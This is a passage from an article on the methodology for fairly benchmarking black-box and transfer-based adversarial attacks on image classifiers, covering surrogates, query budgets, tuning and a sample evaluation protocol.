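| Four convolutional networks, two of them adversarially trained | 31.9% | 37.3% |
| Two transformers and two state-space models | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| All eight | 27.6% | 27.0% |

CGAttack is clearly ahead in the first row and clearly behind in the second, so the near-tie over all eight victims doesn't represent either group. Adding one more victim like the adversarially trained Inception-v3 would put CGAttack first overall.

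Testing against a single victim can be misleading because the ranking of attacks can change with the architecture. For targeted attacks with 10,000 queries and 2% of the image covered, Gupta and colleagues list success rates against ResNet-50 of 43.0% for STROKE and 57.8% for IMPACT, an earlier patch attack. STROKE leads by 80.0% to 35.4% against VGG-16 and by 70.8% to 48.2% against ViT-B/16, so a test on ResNet-50 alone would have favored IMPACT. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because Gupta and colleagues took IMPACT's figures from the IMPACT paper.

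Averages over victims can include the surrogates. BlackboxBench computes most transfer attacks on ResNet-50 and then counts ResNet-50 among the 17 victims. Attacks that combine several surrogates use five networks, all of which are among the victims. If two attacks both succeed on 70% of images against networks they haven't used, and always succeed against their own surrogates, the attack with one surrogate averages 71.8% and the attack with five averages 78.8%. The best pair of combined attacks that Zheng and colleagues found averaged 78.5% and used all five surrogates. Other pairs built on the same leading attack averaged about 75%, so the choice of victims could account for the whole lead. Leaving each attack's surrogates out of its average would remove the advantage but give the attacks different victims, so the fairest average covers only networks that no attack in the comparison used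 as a surrogate.

A table with one row per victim avoids most of these problems, because readers can apply weights that match the networks they care about. Researchers who also report an average should choose its weights before seeing the results and state those weights in the paper.

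## Re-testing attacks under equal conditions

A comparison is unfair if one attack has help that the other lacks, even if the victims are chosen carefully. People who propose a new attack often give it more knowledge, computing time or tuning than the older attacks they compare it with. Several groups have since rerun published attacks with some of these advantages evened out. Some claims held up, but many leads shrank and a few reversed.

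### What the attacker has to work with

Suya and colleagues sort the attacks in their survey by four things:

- whether the attacker can query the victim before submitting a final image
- what a query returns: the label alone, the scores of the top few classes, or all the scores
- how far the attacker's data overlaps with the victim's training data: not at all, partly or completely
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

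An attacker who downloads a ready-made surrogate counts as having the kind of data that the surrogate's developers used. Of the resulting 24 combinations, 12 contain none of the 164 attacks in the survey.

Attacks from different combinations can belong in the same comparison, because anyone with more access can run an attack that needs less. Suya and colleagues give an example with targeted attacks, a limit of 100,000 queries and a victim that returns only the score of its top class. Their adaptation of the Square Attack clearly beat the best earlier attack designed for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than both over most of the range. A new attack for this setting therefore has to beat SignFlip before anyone can call it the best available.

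### The same surrogates for both attacks

ODS-RGF is a score-based attack that uses the gradients of four surrogate models to choose its search directions. Its inventors compared it with the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, and found that ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a third attack, Hybrid-Square, which also uses the four surrogates. For each image, Hybrid-Square first computes an adversarial example on the surrogates and submits it to the victim model, then runs the Square Attack only if that example fails.

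| Attack | Use of the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | first attempt | 100% | 117 |

With the same surrogates, the older attack needs less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one. Most of the saving must come from the first attempt. If the Square Attack took its usual 2,317 queries on each image where the first attempt failed, an average of 117 would mean that it failed on only 5% of images. The true share is probably smaller, because those images tend to be harder to attack.

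The re-test overturns the claim that ODS-RGF makes the best use of the surrogates. It doesn't show that the Square Attack searches better, because Suya and colleagues didn't test ODS-RGF with the same initial transfer attempt. If ODS-RGF started that way and then took its usual 1,242 queries on the 5% of images where transfer failed, it would average about 63 queries, fewer than Hybrid-Square. But it might do much worse, since the surrogates' gradients are probably least useful on those images. Suya and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because Hybrid-Square follows an earlier attack by Suya.

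In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues rank MCG-Attack first among score-based attacks and CISA first among decision-based ones. Both use surrogate models, but many of the attacks they were compared with, such as the Square Attack and HopSkipJump, do not. The rankings are useful to someone who has suitable surrogates and wants to use an attack as published. They don't show whether MCG-Attack would still lead if the Square Attack's first attempt were also generated with the same surrogates. The rankings would be easier to interpret if they separated attacks that use surrogates from those that don't, and included surrogate-assisted versions of the simple attacks in the first group.

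The lead may also depend on how well the surrogates match the victim, since MCG-Attack did far worse against MambaVision than against a ResNet-50 in Song and colleagues' tests.

### Whether the queries help

Some attacks use a few queries to improve a transfer attack. With m surrogates, the attacker gives surrogate i a weight w_i and looks for the change that raises the weighted sum of their losses most:

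$$\delta(w)=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(x+\delta)$$

Here L_i measures how far surrogate i's prediction is from the correct label. The attacker submits the resulting image, adjusts the weights based on the victim model's output, and tries again. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) presents such an attack and contrasts it with earlier ensembles, which typically weighted all surrogates equally.

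In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested whether this refinement justifies the queries it uses. They compared eight published attacks with simple baselines on 11 victim models, in 17 settings across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The original papers had given these attacks anywhere from three to twenty surrogates. In the benchmark, the surrogates and the victim come from the same family of architectures in the homogeneous settings but not in the heterogeneous ones. Other settings use victims that are more resistant to attack. Brau and colleagues kept the query budgets the same across settings and reported the success rate and the average number of queries per success.

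The published attacks did worse than the baselines in every type of setting. Brau and colleagues found that refinement never beat an ensemble with equal weights, and that an attacker did better by using queries only to check whether an image fooled the victim. Success depended mostly on the choice of surrogates. It was high when they came from the victim's model family and fell sharply otherwise. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, 2024) also reports a significant drop when the surrogates are all convolutional and the victim is a transformer.

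The checking baseline matters because repeated attempts raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing. If each new image has an independent 20% chance of fooling the victim, five attempts succeed 67% of the time. An attack that adjusts its weights after each query and reaches 67% in five queries has therefore gained nothing from the adjustments. Comparing its 67% with the 20% for a single attempt would make the adjustments look very effective.

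This finding concerns attacks reported to have high success after only a few queries. It fits the result for Hybrid-Square, where the surrogates also seem to have been enough to succeed on nearly all the images at the first attempt. Feedback from the victim can still be useful, since the Square Attack relies on nothing else and succeeded on every image in the test above, though it took thousands of queries.

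### Surrogates that share the victim's training data

Even when every attack uses the same surrogates, the test can give all of them an unrealistic advantage. In most ImageNet tests, the surrogates and victims were trained on the same images with the same 1,000 labels, and a real attacker may have neither. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 attacks and finds that the tests of all of them used shared labels or shared training data.

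To measure the effect, they collected about two million pictures from Flickr, Google and similar services. They cleaned the pictures for a small set of classes by hand and trained surrogates on roughly 1,000 images per class. They then trained a separate network to generate perturbations that fool these surrogates. They tested the perturbations on three ordinary ImageNet networks and measured each network's drop in accuracy in percentage points. They repeated the test with surrogates trained on ImageNet.

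| Surrogates | 14 classes, separate data | 24 classes, separate data | 1,000 classes, victim's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Surrogates that share the victim's data and labels cause a loss 4 to 14 points larger than the 24-class surrogates do. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that this prior knowledge makes transfer attacks look stronger than they are.

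The experiment is convincing evidence that sharing data increases the loss, but it doesn't show how much of the extra loss comes from sharing. The surrogates in the last column also have about 40 times as many classes and far more training images. The number of classes matters a great deal on its own. With the three surrogates in the first row, the loss was only 33.6 points when they had two classes, so going from two classes to 24 added more than sharing the data did. Training 1,000-class surrogates on the collected pictures would have separated the two effects.

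Two attacks that both use ImageNet surrogates have the same advantage, so their ranking may still be right. Their success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve without knowing what data the victim's developers used.

### Equal iterations, equal gradients and equal time

Pure transfer attacks make no queries, so papers usually compare them after the same number of iterations on the surrogate. Suya and colleagues object that attackers care about time, and an iteration takes longer in some attacks than in others. They computed targeted attacks on an ensemble of four surrogates, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255, and applied them to a DenseNet-201. They used 100 test images that every victim classified correctly.

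After 100 iterations, SMI-FGSM, which stabilises its steps by combining gradients from different regions of the image, was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing. But MIDI-FGSM runs almost twice as fast, and it came out ahead when both attacks had 30 minutes for each batch of five images. Its success rate was below 20% at the usual limit of 40 iterations but later reached nearly 80%, so stopping at 40 had greatly understated how well it can do. The test used only 100 images, which is too few to rank two attacks this close together with confidence, but enough to show that the 60-point rise is real.

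Running an attack for more iterations doesn't always help. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, one attack's success peaked at around ten iterations and then fell, even though its loss on the surrogates kept improving. Its success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, so that couldn't show when to stop either. The experimenter therefore has to choose a stopping rule in advance, without checking the victim after each iteration.

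Suya and colleagues acknowledge that running time has a drawback as a standard because it depends on the hardware and the code. They ran one experiment at a time on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. An attack that processes 20 copies of an image in each iteration would gain much more from a larger card, which could handle the copies in parallel, than an attack that processes one copy. Rewriting one attack's code to run faster could also change the ranking without any change in the method.

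Counting gradient computations on the surrogate avoids this problem. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, used this count to re-test three methods called VT, IR and TAIG. VT (variance tuning) adds random noise to the image and computes 20 gradients in every iteration. Li, Guo and colleagues built baselines that average the gradients over the same kinds of altered images, with the same number of computations. The baselines did better than the original methods, so the extra gradients probably explain most of the original gains, for which the methods' inventors had offered more elaborate explanations.

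This result also affects how to read *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 review, which reports that several later attacks fail to beat VMI-FGSM, the version of variance tuning with momentum. VMI-FGSM averages 52.7% in the review's test, and 10 of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it score lower. The review attributes this to unfair comparisons in earlier papers. But its own test gives every untargeted attack ten iterations, so VMI-FGSM in its usual form computes about 200 gradients while an attack such as AI-FGTM computes ten. Plain MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison for AI-FGTM because it also computes one gradient per iteration. AI-FGTM still scores lower, at 36.3% against 38.3%, so the criticism holds for this attack, but the gap is two points instead of 16. The review recommends that future papers report how much computation their attacks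 use.

Which attack does better can also depend on whether the comparison fixes the number of queries or the running time. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception-v3, BayesOpt and RayS. BayesOpt fits a statistical model to its past queries to choose the next one, which saves queries but takes a lot of local computing. It had the higher success rate at low query counts, but RayS had a much higher rate for the same running time. BayesOpt is the better choice if each query costs money or risks detection, and RayS is better if the attacker can query freely. Papers can easily report the gradient count, running time and hardware, since all three fit on one line of a results table.

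### A stronger base attack

Many transfer methods are additions to a simple base attack. Their inventors usually test them on I-FGSM, which repeats small steps along the sign of the gradient, or on its momentum version. Li, Guo and colleagues asked whether the additions still help when the base attack is good.

The TA-Bench benchmark contains more than 30 methods. It uses ten ImageNet networks, each as a surrogate for the other nine, and 5,000 images that all ten classify correctly. Each attack runs for 100 iterations with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. A search through combinations of known techniques produced a much stronger base attack, which adds noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses momentum. The table gives average success rates over all surrogates, calculated from the published accuracies. The four additions to this base all target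 features in the middle layers of the surrogate.

| Method | On I-FGSM | Gain | On the stronger base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base attack alone | 8.4% | | 57.6% | |
| NAA | 27.4% | +18.9 | 57.4% | −0.2 |
| ILA++ | 20.2% | +11.7 | 58.5% | +0.9 |
| FIA | 19.9% | +11.5 | 45.9% | −11.7 |
| TAP | 8.8% | +0.3 | 48.5% | −9.1 |

NAA more than triples the success rate of the weak base attack but does not improve the strong one, and FIA makes the strong one worse. The middle-layer methods and the improvements to the base attack seem to fix some of the same weaknesses, so combining them gains less than the sum of their separate gains.

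Other methods kept their advantage. SE, which is designed for vision transformers, succeeded on 81.4% of images with DeiT-B as the surrogate, compared with 63.4% for the stronger base alone. MoreBayesian, which fine-tunes the surrogate, raised success from 64.3% to 72.9% with a ResNet-50. Li, Guo and colleagues invented MoreBayesian themselves, but the 2026 review, which calls it MBA, independently ranks it first among ensemble attacks.

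The two benchmarks give conflicting results for DRA, another method that fine-tunes the surrogate. In the 2026 review, DRA has the highest average success rate of all the model-related attacks, at 86.4%. In TA-Bench, its success rate on the stronger base attack is 48.9%, 15 points lower than that base attack alone. The review tests such methods on the momentum version of I-FGSM, and DRA also does well on the weak base attack in TA-Bench. The choice of base attack could explain the conflict, although the review also uses different victim models and twice the perturbation limit.

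Some methods may have lost because their settings suit the weak base. In TA-Bench, Li, Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by re-tuning the additions for each surrogate, using 500 images that were not in the test. They tuned on the victim networks themselves, which a real transfer attacker couldn't do, but they reached nearly the same conclusions on 15 further victims.

Equalising the conditions can also change the method under test. Admix, which mixes a little of another picture into the image, normally averages gradients over several copies, but TA-Bench allows only one copy per iteration to limit computation. Under this limit, adding Admix to the stronger base lowered average success from 57.6% to 55.9%. This is evidence against the one-copy version at its default settings and may not apply to the original.

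### Equal tuning

Most re-tests take each attack's settings from its original paper. This favours attacks that were tuned on models similar to those in the re-test. It also doesn't correct for the tuning that went into the newest attack, which its inventors may have adjusted many times on the same images they use to report results.

Suppose 20 versions of an attack all have a true success rate of 50%, and an experimenter tries each of them on 100 images. If their sampling errors were independent, the best version would appear to succeed on about 59%. The inflation is smaller in practice because all the versions run on the same images, so their errors are correlated. But the measured success rate of a baseline that the experimenter tries only once isn't inflated in this way.

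Both attacks should therefore get the same number of tuning trials, on images that the final test doesn't use. Equal numbers aren't perfectly fair, since an attack with six adjustable settings needs more trials than an attack with one. But an attack that is hard to tune is also less useful to a real attacker. Reporting the number of trials lets readers judge how fair the comparison is.

### Harder settings

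Suya and colleagues argue that many comparisons are too easy to be informative. With a generous perturbation limit, almost every attack succeeds on nearly all images against an ordinary victim, so the success rates barely differ. When they halved the limit to 8/255, some success rates fell below 60%. Against an adversarially trained victim, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. The ranking can also change. SMIMI-FGSM led in most of their settings but lost to VMI-FGSM and a closely related attack against one robust victim.

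Newer victim models can have the same effect as robust ones. In TA-Bench, GAPF, which uses a trained network to generate perturbations, fooled VGG-19 on 93.8% of images, about as often as the stronger base attack. On the newer ViT-B, GAPF succeeded on 14.2% of images, compared with 50.5% for the base attack. Testing only on older convolutional networks would have made the two attacks look nearly equal.

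A setting can also be too hard. In the 2026 review, 24 of 25 targeted attacks succeed on at most 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained victim, so their success rates are as little use for ranking them as 24 scores near 100% would be. A better comparison uses several norm limits, including some at which the attacks' success rates are well above 0% and well below 100%.

### Reimplementation errors and starting points

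The 25th attack in that comparison, OPS, has a targeted success rate of 45.2% against the same robust victim. This is hard to believe, because its rate against VGG-16, which has no defence, is only 19.7%. The entries for defended victims may count any wrong label as a success, which could explain the higher rate, since untargeted rates against this victim are around 40% even for weak attacks.

A re-test can also fail to reproduce an attack. Suya and colleagues wanted to include a Bayesian optimisation attack with better published results than the version they ended up testing. Its published code ran extremely slowly and the attack didn't succeed, and its authors didn't answer their questions. Suya and colleagues then used the weaker version, which lost to the Square Attack on both queries and time. Their result is fair for the code they ran, but it doesn't confirm or refute the better published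 results.

The best protection against coding mistakes is to repeat one published result under its original conditions before changing anything. If the new success rate differs from the published one by more than sampling error, the experimenter should find the cause before continuing. Without this step, nobody can tell whether an attack did worse because the conditions became fair or because the new code has a mistake.

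Every attack should also start from the same points, as in the tests by Reza and colleagues, because a lucky start can be enough to fool the classifier on many images. In one test by Suya and colleagues, the Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images with its first query, which adds random noise before the attack has received any feedback. Two score-based attacks that begin with different kinds of noise may therefore have different success rates before either starts to search. If one attack starts from a transferred image, the other should start from the same image.

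### A protocol for two attacks on three victims

Suppose attack A is a random search and attack B uses surrogate gradients to choose its directions. B's inventors claim that it succeeds more often within 5,000 queries. The experimenter fixes the following before the test:

- the victims, which are a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with their exact weights and preprocessing
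- the feedback, which is the full list of class scores
- the surrogates, which are VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and DeiT-B for both attacks
- one starting image per source image, computed on the surrogates and given to both attacks, with its first check counting as a query
- the goal, which is any wrong label within an l-infinity limit of 8/255 after saving the image as a PNG file
- 1,000 validation images, one per class, with each victim attacked on those it classifies correctly
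- 20 trial settings for each attack, tested on 200 other images against a fourth network
- the random seeds, and one published result for each attack to reproduce first

For every image, victim and attack, the experimenter then records the labels before and after the attack, the query at which it first succeeded, the norm of the saved perturbation, the number of surrogate gradients, the running time and the seed. If the victims classify 800, 840 and 640 images correctly, the test needs at most 22.8 million queries.

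The printed results include the settings, the hardware, the curves of success against queries, and a table like this one. The numbers in this example are invented. The third column shows how often the starting image alone was enough for the attack to succeed.

| Victim | Images | Start alone | A | B | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 800 | 70% | 98% | 97% | 16 | 8 |
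| Swin-B | 840 | 55% | 90% | 95% | 14 | 56 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 640 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 56 | 24 |

A leads by one point on the ordinary ResNet-50, which is within sampling error (paired 95% interval −0.2 to 2.2 points). B leads by 3.1 to 6.9 points on Swin-B, and A leads by 2.3 to 7.7 points on the robust network. The claim for B therefore holds for one of the three victim models.

The third column lets readers separate the successes of each search from those due to the surrogates. On Swin-B, the transferred starting image fails for 378 test images. A then succeeds on 294 of these and B on 336. If A had started from the unaltered image while B kept its transferred start, B's lead would have included whatever the surrogates contributed at the first query, and readers could not have told from the table how much that was.
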